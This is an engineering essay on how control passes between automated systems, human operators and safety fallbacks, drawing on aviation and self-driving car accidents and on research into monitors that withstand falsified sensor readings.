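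So the crew were wrong twice about who was in control. At first, the pilot acted as though the column had the final say while the autopilot was flying. Then the autopilot disconnected, and the crew missed that too. Because it disconnected late, the fallback, here a human pilot, took over in a state he was poorly placed to recover from. Cutting the power could save the aircraft, but pushing on the column could not. When the fallback is a human, the recoverable set depends on what that person understands as well as on what the machine can do.

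The same conflict led to a crash that killed 264 people at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. The first officer of an Airbus A300 accidentally triggered the go-around mode during the approach. The captain noticed and said so, but the crew then switched on the autopilot with that mode still active and kept pushing the nose down to land. The stabiliser moved to its nose-up limit. When the captain gave up on the landing and added power, the nose rose to 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled.

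Ten months earlier, Airbus had issued a modification that let pilots disconnect the autopilot above 400 feet by applying force to the controls. The NTSB wanted this to work at any height and wanted a clear alert whenever the stabiliser moved. It judged that either an automatic disconnection or an alert would probably have prevented the accident, and noted that autopilots on Boeing and Douglas aircraft already disconnected in several such conflicts. In January 1995 the French agency, which had collected seven related events since 1989, recommended that pilots keep priority over the automation in all circumstances. Automatic trim also worked against the crews in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, after a false sensor reading triggered it (discussed in the next section).

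### Air France 447: a switch that everyone noticed

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot and the automatic thrust disconnected. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat immediately said, "I have the controls."

The same fault changed how the aircraft responded to him. An Airbus A330 normally flies under "normal law", in which computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. When the speed readings became unreliable, this one switched to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law. But the pilot flying held the nose up, and the aircraft left its safe range in less than a minute.

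A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds and stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The warning depended on the angle at which air met the wings, and the computers treated that angle as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, correctly, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. Anyone who took silence to mean safety would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. It is uncertain whether the pilots did, because neither mentioned the warning.

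The two men also lost track of which of them had control. The co-pilot on the left took priority, and the one on the right took it back almost immediately without saying so. Two minutes later both were moving their sidesticks at the same time. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

This accident is only partly a case of mode confusion, though people often cite it as one. The crew knew that the autopilot was off, and one of them named the new control law. Investigators listed difficulty in understanding what that law implied among many factors, including surprise, confusing displays and a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude. Under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, the accident would count as mode confusion if the pilot still expected the aircraft to prevent a stall, but no recording can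 settle whether the pilot did. The flight does show that people can learn the name of a mode without understanding what the machine will no longer do for them.

### Handing over to someone who was not driving

Those pilots were at least sitting at the controls of an aircraft they were supposed to be watching. An automated car may hand over to someone who has been reading. Let T be the time such a person needs to take over. If the car continues at speed v until then and the driver brakes at a, it needs a distance of

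d = vT + v²/(2a)

In the braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s and decelerating at 6 m/s² takes 33 metres to stop once the driver brakes. It travels another 20 metres for every second the driver needs before braking.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured T for 26 drivers in a motorway simulator with no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 when the drivers had been reading, but individual times ranged from 2 to 26 seconds. The formula gives 125 metres for the 4.6-second median and about 550 for the slowest driver, so a designer who plans for the median leaves half of the drivers too little room.

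UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's supervision, handles this with a *transition demand*. The system signals the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally a controlled stop. The manoeuvre can start immediately after a severe failure, but otherwise no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve on its own.

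Ten seconds is more than most of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers needed but too short for the slowest, so the controlled stop is essential. The driver is the first fallback and the controlled stop is the second, and only the second has to work in an emergency.

Many cars on the road are only partly automated. They steer and control their speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over immediately. A driver who mistakes such a car for one that gives a transition demand will wrongly expect to have ten seconds to take over. This mode confusion is about the whole vehicle and isn't caused by any single switch.

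Takeover time also measures when a person's hands return to the controls, which may be well before they understand the situation. The pilot of flight 447 took the controls quickly but did not understand what was happening.

### Testing the remedies

Announcing every switch can prevent some of these surprises. Rushby tested this by adding two things to his model: a light that was on exactly when the altitude limit was armed, and a pilot who sometimes misremembered the setting. The light removed every surprise that followed from the pilot's own actions, provided that the pilot looked at it before each action. That is hard for anyone who is busy, and in the simulator incident the captain would have had only a tenth of a second to look.

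A person can also notice an announcement and do nothing useful with it. As a Boeing 747 approached Tahiti in 1993, the automatic throttle changed to go-around mode. The pilot who was not flying read the new mode aloud, but neither pilot discussed it or said that the automation was now set to climb. The other pilot held the throttle levers back against the motor until one slipped from his grip about two seconds before touchdown. That engine went to full power, and the aircraft ran off the runway into the lagoon.

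More announcements can make mode confusion worse. On flight 447, one pilot read out a string of fault messages in no clear order, and none of them stated plainly that the airspeed readings disagreed. Sarter and Woods, whose advice Bredereke and Lankenau summarise, suggest using sound or touch when a person's eyes are already busy. That takes some of the load off vision, but the person's total attention is still limited. When control chatters, as in the car that changed controllers ten times a second, announcing each change is useless, and even the version with hysteresis could produce twelve messages a minute.

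Sarter and Woods also recommend fewer and simpler modes. The crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990, which killed 92 people, shows why. The aircraft entered a descent mode with the engines at idle. Pilots could activate that mode in at least three ways, including by selecting a lower altitude while the autopilot was already levelling off. But each mode usually exists because somebody needs it, and a Simplex system needs at least two controllers.

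Designers can instead make a command mean the same thing in every mode. Bredereke and Lankenau worked with a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself. The user doesn't choose this mode and may not notice it, so after a detour she would probably still be pointing the joystick straight ahead while the chair faced a new direction. The designers had the chair interpret the joystick relative to the chair's original heading until the user moved the joystick. She can now cross a corridor full of people by pointing forward, whether or not she knows which mode the chair is in. This worked because the unmoved joystick indicated where she wanted to go, whereas a swerving car has less information about what its driver wants.

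The rule against silent switching is the easiest to defend, because a person can't correct a belief without evidence that it is wrong. The A310's quiet stabiliser broke this rule, and so do services that replace one language model with another without telling the user (covered in a later section). The rule also applies when control switches back. A driver who has just taken the wheel from the fallback needs to know if the network is about to take it back.

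Leaving the person enough time works only when the danger develops slowly. The car in the braking example is 38.7 metres from the obstacle and, at its present speed, will hit it in less than two seconds. Auto GCAS also waits until almost the last possible moment to act. In such cases the machine has to act first and explain afterwards. It should also keep control until the person has shown that they are ready. Regulation No. 157 requires this during a transition demand, when a hand on the wheel is not enough unless the system also detects that the driver is attentive.

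## When the fallback is the one in error

Letting the machine act first is good advice only if the machine's action is safe. That was the last of the four premises behind the fallback's authority, and accidents have shown three ways it can fail. The monitor can report a danger that does not exist, so a sound fallback acts at the wrong time. The fallback's action can be harmful in the state the system is in when it starts. Two protections can interfere with each other, or engineers can disable one to prevent that interference.

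### Qantas 72: a stall that was not happening

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. Its stall protection, the feature that Air France 447 lost in alternate law, was active. With this protection, the flight control computers lower the nose when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which air meets the wings, passes a limit, even if the pilot is pulling the nose up.

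One of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later the computers reacted to a false angle of attack and pitched the aircraft down. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but for about two seconds it had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it returned to its altitude. The dive threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling, and at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

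The computers compared the values from the three units 25 times a second and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either value differed too much from the middle of the three, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They rejected any unit that stayed wrong for more than one second. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted one new average without comparing it with anything.

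Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 sends a half-second spike of 50 degrees. The computers ignore it. But if unit 1 sends another spike exactly as the 1.2 seconds end, the computers average 50 and 2 and act on an angle of 26 degrees. Two mechanisms can then lower the nose, one by moving the elevators up to 4 degrees and the other by up to 6, and the computers add the two commands together.

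Always using the middle value would have avoided this, but the designers decided against it because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong by a similar amount, which makes the middle value wrong even when the sensor on the left is accurate. The design they chose guarded against that error but allowed a much rarer one, which their reviews, safety assessment and simulations all missed.

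The fault caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours, and the ATSB judged that a worse outcome was very unlikely. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waits two seconds before it acts, which is longer than the one second the computers take to reject a faulty unit. The designers had made the fallback slower to act where a needless dive would do the most harm. Airbus has since changed the calculation so that false data from a single unit cannot cause a dive.

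### Boeing 737 MAX: a protection that kept coming back

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changes how the aircraft handles at a high angle of attack. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot flying by hand with the flaps up reaches a high angle of attack, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down, so the control column feels heavier as the pilot pulls. MCAS is a handling aid rather than a complete second controller, but it has the parts of a fallback: a trigger, an action, and a rule for when it may act again.

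In the original design, a single sensor triggered MCAS. On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air flight 610, which had just left Jakarta with 189 people on board. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report, gives a second-by-second account. After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it with the trim switch on the control wheel. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. MCAS activated at least 17 times in just over four minutes.

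Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees from its current position. If a pilot reverses only 1.5 degrees of each movement, the aircraft is 4 degrees out of trim after four activations. The captain reversed enough of the movements to hold altitude, then handed control to the first officer, who did not reverse enough. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing everyone on board.

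Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds and could counter an unwanted activation with the column alone. These assumptions are nearly true for a single activation from a trimmed state. Boeing's simulator tests did not include a full 2.5-degree movement, and its analysis did not evaluate the combined effects of repeated movements. The company rated the failure "major", a category that did not require the more rigorous analysis that could have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

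In effect, the analysis treated the pilots as a fallback for MCAS, which neither their manuals nor their training mentioned. Pulling the column back normally stops automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed the system so that this didn't work while MCAS was operating. The pilots could still shut off the trim motor with two switches. A different crew had done so on the same aircraft's previous flight, after 12 activations and about three minutes and 40 seconds, and landed safely.

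On 10 March 2019, false sensor data triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. The Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults for the false data. The NTSB (2023) concluded instead that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, but it accepted the finding about the role of MCAS. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB also argued the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even if that is right, the design relied on people under severe pressure to diagnose the problem correctly.

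The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) describes three changes to MCAS that address the false trigger, the repetition and the size of the movement. MCAS now compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. After acting once, it cannot act again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold. It must also stop while the pilot still has enough control through the column.

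The second change is a form of hysteresis. The old five-second wait was a dwell time, which limited how often MCAS could act but not how far it could move the stabiliser in total. The first change works because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the safe response when they disagree is for MCAS to do nothing. Doing nothing isn't safe when the fallback is the only protection against a crash.

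### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her and then stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet. She survived, but Koopman (2024) notes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the taxi came to rest with a rear wheel on her leg.

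The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for General Motors. According to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car hit her, and misjudged its own position. These errors led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

The monitor was therefore at fault, but the fallback was also unsafe in that state. Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, and a designer could prove that it avoids every other vehicle on the road. That proof would not have protected the woman unless its model allowed for a person under the car. The car had already stopped, and with her under it, staying there was far safer than pulling over.

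The threshold formula N/(N + M) shows how cautious a stationary car should be. If dragging a person is ten thousand times as bad as blocking a lane until somebody has looked under the car, the car should stay put whenever the probability that someone is under it exceeds about one in ten thousand. After most street-level collisions, a car could not establish from its own sensors that the probability is lower than that.

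Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, which Krisher (2023) reported would keep them stationary in similar cases. The benefit depends on how the car recognises a similar case. If it must first detect a trapped pedestrian, it can repeat the original mistake. A rule to stay put after any collision the car can't fully interpret wouldn't depend on that detection. Staying put can also be unsafe, for example on a railway crossing.

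### Uber: emergency braking that was switched off

Uber's case is the reverse of Qantas 72, because worry about needless interventions left the car without a working fallback. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how one of the company's test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a 49-year-old woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

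The car came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were inactive whenever Uber's system drove, according to CollisionWeek. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the Volvo system's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

Uber's system first detected the woman about six seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour. It classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object and lost the record of her movement, which it needed to predict a collision. At 1.3 seconds before the impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber's engineers had programmed it not to brake hard then, to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The company relied on the operator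 to intervene, but the system could not alert the operator.

At 6 m/s², the braking rate in the earlier examples, a car at that speed needs 31 metres to stop, so it must start braking about 1.6 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. At 1.3 seconds it has only 25 metres. Braking then would not have prevented the collision but would have reduced the impact speed from 19 to about 8 m/s. It is harder to estimate what Volvo's system would have done, because that depends on when it would have detected her.

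Two braking systems can often share a car without much conflict, because the car can apply whichever braking request is larger. But it then brakes for both systems' false alarms. If each brakes needlessly once in 10,000 kilometres, on separate occasions, the car does so twice. Needless braking is a nuisance and can cause a rear-end collision, but engineers can measure how often it happens and adjust the thresholds. The same method doesn't work for steering, because choosing the larger request makes no sense when one system steers left and the other steers right.

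### Limiting the damage of a mistaken fallback

An engineer can tell these faults apart by asking what would have happened if the monitor's reading had been correct. On Qantas 72 and the two 737 MAX flights, the protection would not have acted. The Cruise taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. In Tempe, better tracking might have led to earlier braking, but even when the system reached the correct conclusion, it had no effect because Uber had suppressed the response.

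Better sensing would therefore have helped in every case. But nobody had predicted these errors, and a designer can't rely on predicting the next one. Limits on what the fallback may do work even when the cause of the error is unknown. If the original MCAS had been able to move the stabiliser by only 2.5 degrees in total, the false reading on flight 610 would still have triggered it, but the pilots would have had to pull hard once instead of struggling against it for several minutes.

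Such limits can also make a fallback too weak for a real emergency. A stall protection that could move the elevators by only 1 degree would have injured fewer people on Qantas 72, but it might not prevent a stall. If the designers know in which situations a mistake is most dangerous, a better compromise is to vary the limit with the situation, as Airbus did with the two-second wait near the ground.

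### Hard and soft limits

Letting a person overrule the fallback is another defence against its mistakes. Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to overrule *flight envelope protection*, the software that keeps an aircraft within its limits of angle, speed and load. On Airbus aircraft, the computers ignore any part of a command that would exceed these limits, although the crew can switch to a different control law with fewer protections. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

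Supporters of hard limits argue that the limits let a pilot react to an emergency with full force and without hesitating. When US Airways flight 1549 lost both engines to birds in January 2009 and landed on the Hudson River, the limits let the captain pull the sidestick fully back without risking a stall.

Supporters of soft limits point to China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell into a near-vertical dive off San Francisco in 1985. The crew recovered at about 10,000 feet by pulling an estimated 5.5 times the force of gravity, more than twice the design limit. A hard limit would have blocked this manoeuvre, which damaged the tail. Airbus replied that its protections would have kept the aircraft out of the dive. That may be true if the protections are working, but an override matters most when they fail.

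The choice depends on how often each party is wrong when they disagree. Let f be the share of the fallback's activations that are false. Suppose the pilot overrides a false activation with probability g and a necessary one with probability b, and that both kinds of uncorrected error are equally harmful. The power to override then reduces harm if

f × g > (1 − f) × b

If g is 0.9 and b is 0.05, an override is worth having when more than about 5% of activations are false. With those values, a protection should have a hard limit if one in a thousand of its activations is false, but not if one in ten is.

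The relevant measure is f, the share of activations that are false, which can be high even if false activations are very rare. The A330's fault caused a dive on one flight in 28 million hours. If its stall protection were needed only once in 3 million hours, there would be about nine necessary activations in that time for the one false one, making f about 10%. Safety figures per flight hour can therefore make a fallback look more trustworthy than it is when it activates.

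The value of g depends on the design as well as the pilot. The captain of Qantas 72 recognised the error at once but could not act on it for two seconds. The pilots of Lion Air 610 could have intervened, but they didn't know enough to do so in time. An override helps little unless the operator knows about it beforehand and can use it without first diagnosing the fault. The FAA drew the stricter conclusion from the 737 MAX that safe flight after a foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a special procedure.

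An override also needs a duration. The captain's trim switch overruled MCAS, but only until five seconds after the captain released it. If an override expires while the false reading continues, the operator has to keep renewing it, and the fallback can prevail the first time the operator fails to do so.

### The ground-collision system

Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic pull-up system, warns the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot does not react, so it still works when the pilot can't respond. The pilot can easily override it.

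The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rarely takes control needlessly because it waits until about the last 1.5 seconds in which recovery is possible. Pilots who intend to pull up will usually have done so by then, so if they haven't, that is evidence that something is wrong. If the system activated earlier, it would have to rely on the predicted path alone.

The override adds little risk because the pilots who need rescuing are often unconscious and cannot use it. In the formula, b, the probability that the pilot overrides a necessary activation, is zero for an unconscious pilot. A pilot who is awake but disoriented could still cancel a recovery that would have saved the aircraft. A hard limit would protect that pilot, but it would also leave every other pilot unable to stop a false recovery.

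A false activation is also less harmful on a fighter than on an airliner. An unexpected pull-up usually takes a fighter into empty sky, and the pilot is strapped in, although it could be dangerous in close formation. On Qantas 72, the fallback pitched the aircraft towards the ground while at least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened.

The pilots this system has saved include the student who lost consciousness over Arizona in 2016. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the US Air Force, began adding it to the F-35 in 2019, seven years ahead of schedule. The company credits it with reducing the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. Lockheed Martin has an interest in that claim, but saves by a system that acts so late are unusually good evidence. An aircraft that is diving at the ground a second or two from the last chance to recover, with no response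 from its pilot, would almost certainly have crashed. If the system acted ten seconds earlier, nobody could know how many of the pilots would have pulled up by themselves.

### A third judge

Auto GCAS can leave the pilot in charge until very late because its pull-up is simple and the ground doesn't move. In city traffic, both the learned controller and its fallback have to interpret a complicated scene, and either may be wrong. Some designers therefore add a third component to choose between them.

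Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, calls its version Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The primary produces an answer, such as the position of the lane, and the guardian only checks whether that answer is valid. The car uses the primary's answer if it is valid and the fallback's if it isn't. This extends majority voting to questions with many possible answers, where three systems might each give a slightly different lane position, leaving no majority.

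Suppose each of the three fails independently with probability ε. The result is wrong if:

- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability ε²
- the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too, with probability ε²(1 − ε)
- the primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε)

The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote among three. If each component fails once in a thousand, the combination fails about three times in a million.

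That result depends mostly on the components failing independently. Suppose one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three, such as low sun shining into every camera. Those shared failures would happen 100 times in a million, over thirty times as often as all the others combined. A better guardian would barely change the total, but giving the guardian a different kind of sensor might lower it.

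### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz

A related arrangement is now entering ordinary cars through NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which the company describes as a "dual-stack architecture". One stack is a safety-certified system for perception and planning. The other is an end-to-end AI system, in which a learned model handles everything from sensor data to driving. This second stack runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in video and reasons about the scene before it acts. The software debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a "Level 2++" system, so a human driver still has to supervise.

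Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports a list of components that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in January 2026, including Alpamayo, classical driving tools and a "policy and safety evaluator". The evaluator's name suggests that it chooses between the learned and certified stacks. But neither this article nor NVIDIA's product page explains how it chooses, for example when the learned stack would steer around a stopped van and the certified one would brake. They also don't mention how long the chosen stack stays in control.

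The evaluator inherits the errors of whichever stack's perception it uses. If it relies on the certified stack, it will miss the same pedestrians as the fallback. If it relies on the learned stack, it can approve that stack's plan to drive through a road wrongly perceived as empty. The evaluator could instead treat an object as real if either stack detects it. If each stack independently missed one object in a thousand, the two together would miss one in a million. But if each also falsely detected an object in one scene in a thousand, the car would brake unnecessarily about twice as often as with one stack.

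### Whether the judge only moves the problem

A judge can be wrong like any other component, and so can a second judge added to check the first. Engineers have to stop adding judges at some point and trust the last one.

The A330 already had several layers of this kind. Each of its three primary flight control computers has two channels, one that calculates the commands and one that repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the results differ for too long, another computer takes over as master. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, which protects against a programming mistake by either team. But both teams worked from the same specification, so a flaw in it would lead both channels to the same wrong result, and the comparison would not detect it. Sha and colleagues had made the same objection to voting among copies of a program.

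The judge helps solve the problem, rather than just moving it, if its task is easier than the controllers' task, as testing for danger usually is. Auto GCAS has an easier task of this kind because the terrain is mapped and the aircraft's recovery is predictable. To tell whether the Cruise taxi could safely move, a judge would have had to detect that a woman was underneath it. The car had missed this, and a second piece of software with the same sensor data might well have missed it too.

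## Attacks on the switching threshold

The sensor errors behind those accidents were unintentional, but an attacker could cause similar errors without breaking into either controller, because the switch acts on whatever the monitor measures.

An attacker may want to suppress a handover that the machine needs, which makes the machine less safe. In the braking example, the fallback has to take over when the obstacle is 38.7 metres away. If a falsified sensor still reads 60 metres at that point, the network stays in charge until the car can no longer stop in time. An attacker may instead want to force handovers that the machine doesn't need, which reduces availability, the share of time in which the capable controller can do its work. For example, a sensor that reads 30 metres on an empty road makes the car brake unnecessarily.

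Earlier methods for finding errors in driving software looked only for overly aggressive driving, according to *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022). The paper also treats excessive caution as a security problem, which it calls "semantic denial of service". It tests whether the software gives up its plan because of objects that, by ordinary driving norms, shouldn't affect it. If so, an attacker could use such an object to stop the car.

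Uber's engineers suppressed emergency braking because they worried about needless manoeuvres. An attacker who causes enough false alarms could push an operator to suppress the fallback for the same reason, so forced handovers can also lead to missed ones.

### False readings and an emergency brake

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) measured both harms in a driving simulator. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses. The simulated car had adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake that acted when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away. In 720 runs without an attack, the researchers reported no collisions in ordinary traffic, and the brake acted only for real hazards.

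They then added the kinds of error that deceptive roadside objects can cause. When the car ahead vanished from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the reappearing car as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Because of a similar fault, Uber's system discarded a pedestrian's history each time it reclassified them.

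Inserting a phantom obstacle instead caused the car to make an emergency stop in 41.8% of highway runs. Most of the phantoms that triggered a stop lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The car hit nothing, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the headway fell below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards, which risks a rear-end collision. When detections flickered on and off between frames, the car alternately braked and accelerated in 52.4% of runs, so an attacker can also cause chattering.

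The researchers put these errors directly into the detector's output rather than attacking a real sensor. Their percentages measure how a common type of controller responds to such errors, not how often an attacker could produce them on a road.

### How many false sensors a switch can tolerate

Suppose two sensors measure the distance to an obstacle, and one reads 60 metres while the other reads 30. If either reading might be false, the monitor can't determine which is correct. With a third sensor, the monitor can tolerate one false reading, because the two genuine readings agree and it can ignore the other.

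A monitor with four sensors can't tolerate two false ones, because the attacker can set two readings of 60 against two of 30. In general, tolerating q false sensors requires 2q + 1 sensors of the same quantity, so that at least one remains after any 2q are removed. With only 2q sensors, the attacker could falsify half of them, and the monitor couldn't determine which half was false.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) extended this to a whole runtime-assurance system. In the mobile phone network it studies, a learned controller balances the load between cells, and a verified fallback stands by. The monitor relies partly on reports from handsets, which an attacker can easily own. Suppose the attacker corrupts q measurement channels, the readings contain no noise and the switch acts without delay. Then a monitor that leaves the capable controller in charge until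 the safety-relevant quantity passes its threshold guarantees safety if and only if the readings still determine that quantity after any 2q channels are removed.

The mathematics describes the system as

x′ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx + a

where x is the state, u the action, y the readings and a the attacker's changes, which affect at most q readings. The safety-relevant quantity is Hx. Suppose the condition fails. Then there is some difference z between two states that changes Hx but shows up, now and later, on only 2q channels. The attacker erases its trace from q of them. The readings now fit the true, dangerous state with those q channels corrupted, and they fit a harmless state with the other q corrupted. No calculation can separate the two. This direction of the proof also assumes that the capable controller, which the attacker can influence, is able to drive the system into the dangerous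 state.

The channels don't all have to measure the same thing, because the monitor can combine readings over time. For example, it can calculate the car's speed towards a stationary obstacle from a single distance sensor. With three distance sensors, it can therefore tolerate one false sensor without needing a speedometer. With two distance sensors and five speedometers, it has seven channels but can't tolerate even one false sensor, because the speedometers alone can't locate the obstacle.

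The number of false channels a monitor can tolerate also depends on which loads it must determine. On a simulated ring of six cells with eight channels, Al-Eryani found that the monitor tolerated one false channel if it needed the load on every cell, two if it needed the load on only one cell, and three if it needed only the total load. Across 32 simulated networks, a safety requirement on total load raised the tolerable number in 78%, but never in networks laid out as a one-way chain. Tan, Ong and colleagues had already shown in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) that, under some further assumptions, essentially the same condition is enough for a controller to keep a machine safe.

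An operator can easily overestimate the tolerable number. When Al-Eryani fitted a model of the six-cell ring to 400 samples, with an error of about 0.14%, the exact test returned three instead of one. The error made some hidden differences technically visible, but they were far too faint to detect in real measurements.

### Random error and deliberate error

When sensors fail at random, an engineer can measure how often they fail, calculate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. According to Al-Eryani, the strongest guarantee of this type is Kaczmarek's bound on the risk from a monitor with known rates of misses and false alarms.

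Errors caused by an attacker have no such rate, because the attacker chooses their timing, size and combination. The dive on Qantas 72 required a false value to arrive at exactly the wrong moment, and an attacker who could choose the timing would not have had to wait for that coincidence.

Collecting more data reduces random error, since the average of a hundred noisy readings is about ten times as precise as one. It does not help if a safe state and a dangerous one produce the same readings. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, the load was safe up to 1. The true load passed 1 at step 16 and reached 52.9, while the monitor's estimate fell below 0.1. The monitor never handed over control in 30 steps. The simulation contained no noise, so better sensors of the same kind would not have helped.

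Cryptography doesn't stop a corrupted handset from sending false reports either. A digital signature can prove that a report came from a particular handset and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the report is true.

### Sensors the attacker cannot reach

The 2q condition assumes that any channel might be false. If the designer knows that an attacker can't reach some of them, the condition only has to hold for removals from the rest. For example, if the car has one distance sensor that nobody can falsify, the monitor can rely on it and ignore the others, however many of them are false.

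In Al-Eryani's network, the trusted channels were counters inside the base stations. Handset owners can change what these count by using the network, but they can't forge the count. With six handset channels and two counters, the system tolerated one false channel. With three counters, the general condition allowed two, but knowing which channels to trust raised the limit to all six handset channels, because three counters are enough to determine the state by themselves. The number is specific to this ring. Two counters in neighbouring cells also worked better than two far apart, though another layout could reverse that.

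A trusted channel is valuable because the attacker can't influence it, and agreement among many untrusted channels can't replace it. Al-Eryani simulated five software agents that scored one another by how well their reports matched. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Under an attack that deceived them consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even though the network left its safe range.

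The same principle helps when an attacker can alter commands. Attar and Lucia (2023), in *A Data-Driven Safety Preserving Control Architecture for Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems*, considered a machine whose capable controller sends commands over a network. They put the switch and the fallback next to the machine, with direct access to its state. The switch works out every state that a received command could produce and hands over to the fallback if any lies outside the permitted region. An attacker on the network therefore can't suppress a necessary handover.

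Attar and Lucia designed their attack detector never to raise a false alarm under ordinary disturbances, because each false alarm would interrupt the task. An attacker can still force a switch to the fallback by sending a bad command. The fallback has no information about the remote controller's goal, so it holds the machine near a safe resting point and the task pauses. Once the machine is close enough to that point, the remote controller can resume. Attar and Lucia tested the design on a simulated pair of water tanks.

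### Acting on every state that fits the readings

A designer without enough sensors to meet the 2q condition can still protect the machine by having the monitor act on the shortest distance reported. If two sensors read 60 and 30 metres and at most one is false, the monitor acts on 30. A false reading can then make the car brake too early, but it can't delay braking, because the monitor never uses a distance longer than the genuine reading.

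Al-Eryani calls this a set-valued monitor. It finds every state that fits the readings, given the assumed number of false channels, and hands over if the worst of them is past the threshold. The table compares it with other monitors under the same attack, again with a safe limit of 1:

| How the monitor decides | Highest true value | Fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one fitting state, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | never |
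| Fits all readings by least squares | 0.770 | step 14 |
| Hands over as soon as the fitting states disagree | 0.228 | step 5 |
| Acts on the worst fitting state | 0.580 | step 13 |

The set-valued monitor kept the system safe and left the capable controller in charge eight steps longer than the monitor that reacted to any disagreement. The least-squares monitor also stayed safe, but its success against this attack is weak evidence that it would withstand others. An attacker who can report any value can usually move a least-squares estimate as far as they like. The set-valued monitor has to project its estimates forward to the present. A version that used the state from the start of its measurement window let the true value reach 18.5.

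With noisy readings, more states fit. Let v be the largest total noise in the readings the monitor uses. Let γ measure how clearly a change in the safety-relevant quantity shows up in the readings that remain after the worst removal of 2q channels. The possible values of that quantity then differ by at most

D = 2v/γ

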